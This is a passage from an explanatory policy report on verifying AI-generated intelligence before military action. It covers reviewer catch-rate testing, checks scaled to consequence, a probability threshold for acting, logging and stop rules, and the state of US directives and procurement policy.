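The staff can measure what share of errors reviewers catch by inserting files with known errors into a training copy of the queue. If reviewers catch the errors in 90 of 100 test files, their true catch rate is probably between about 83% and 95%. Reviewers should not know which files are tests, or they will read those more carefully than usual.

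### Limits by consequence

A wrong lead in an analyst's notebook wastes an afternoon, while a wrong boarding could start a war. The checks should reflect this:

| Use of the model's answer | Minimum check |
|---|---|
| Finding leads | The analyst opens the sources before relying on a lead |
| A report sent outside the office | A source for every claim, a label showing what AI did, and a second reader |
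| A target nomination | The same, plus a reviewer who has not seen the answer and recent evidence about the site |
| An action against a nuclear-armed state | The same, plus a specialist from another agency, and a commander who sees the original evidence |

A commander can also set the required probability in advance. If acting on a false report would cost H, and failing to act on a true one would cost B, acting is worthwhile only when the probability that the report is true exceeds

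H / (H + B)

If wrongly boarding the ship would be nine times as harmful as letting a real shipment pass, the threshold is 90%, far above the 51% in the invented example. Nobody can measure these harms exactly, but even a rough ratio is enough to show that a "roughly even chance" is too weak to justify boarding. The formula leaves out the option of waiting. When the ship will still be within reach tomorrow, checking first is usually better than boarding now or letting it pass. A stated probability is useful here only if the model or analyst who gives it is well calibrated.

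### Logs and conditions for stopping

For each answer that enters a report, the software should save the model's name and version, the prompt, the documents the model received, the full answer, and any later edits with the names of those who made and approved them. An investigator could then tell whether the error about the ship came from the manifest, the search, the model or the analyst. The log needs the same protection as the secrets in it, and users should not be able to alter it.

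The staff should also decide beforehand what would make them stop using the model for a task. One confabulated claim in a released report about a possible attack is reason enough to suspend that use until someone finds the cause. A new model version should have to pass the same tests. If the queue grows so long that reviewers have less than the minimum time for each file, the software should stop accepting nominations.

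Less serious errors need a statistical rule. Suppose the accepted error rate is 1%, and each week staff thoroughly check a random sample of 200 files. They expect to find two errors. If they stop whenever they find six or more, they will stop in about 1.6% of weeks, or a little less than once a year, even when the true rate is still 1%. If the true rate has risen to 5%, they have about a 94% chance of noticing in the first week. These figures, like the earlier calculations of test size, assume that errors are independent.

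### What American rules require

Some of these checks already have a basis in American rules. Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and to separate evidence from judgment, and Directive 206 requires them to cite sources in finished analysis. Both date from 2015 and were written for human analysts, so they do not specify how to check a source that a model has selected or interpreted. It is also unclear whether they apply to the ship report. For logs, FedScoop reports that the National Archives says agencies should keep AI use and results as records when they rely on them in decisions.

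The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A chatbot that writes an intelligence report is not a weapon system, even if the report leads to an attack. The quoted phrase also does not specify how long a person must spend on a decision or what evidence they must see.

A Biden administration framework, issued in October 2024 under National Security Memorandum 25, included a rule closer to the ship case. It barred agencies from distributing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers. The rule might not have covered the ship report, since the analyst could have argued that the report was not based solely on AI. The Trump administration has revoked the memorandum, and the three senators criticised the revocation in their letter.

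Current policy puts more weight on speed than on testing. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of release and created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed in June, calls for AI to be reliable and controllable, but Kane and Chaudhry say it doesn't make any office responsible for this or direct money to it. In May the number of vendors cleared for the most secret networks rose from one to eight, without a matching increase in staff to evaluate their models.

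There is a case for speed, since rivals are adopting the same technology and slow approval can leave troops with an outdated model. But 30 days is short for the tests a targeting system needs. Testing a model on 3,000 files at 20 minutes each takes 1,000 hours of expert time, or about six people working full-time for a month. That is feasible for one narrow task, but not for every task that eight vendors' models might perform.

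American officials told CNN that parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under inconsistent instructions, with no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before an operation. In Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, a source familiar with military policy says there is "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop will prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly troops. Individual commands may have good rules, some of them secret. But a report can pass through several commands before anyone acts on it, and an officer who receives one from another command cannot know which checks its authors were required to make.
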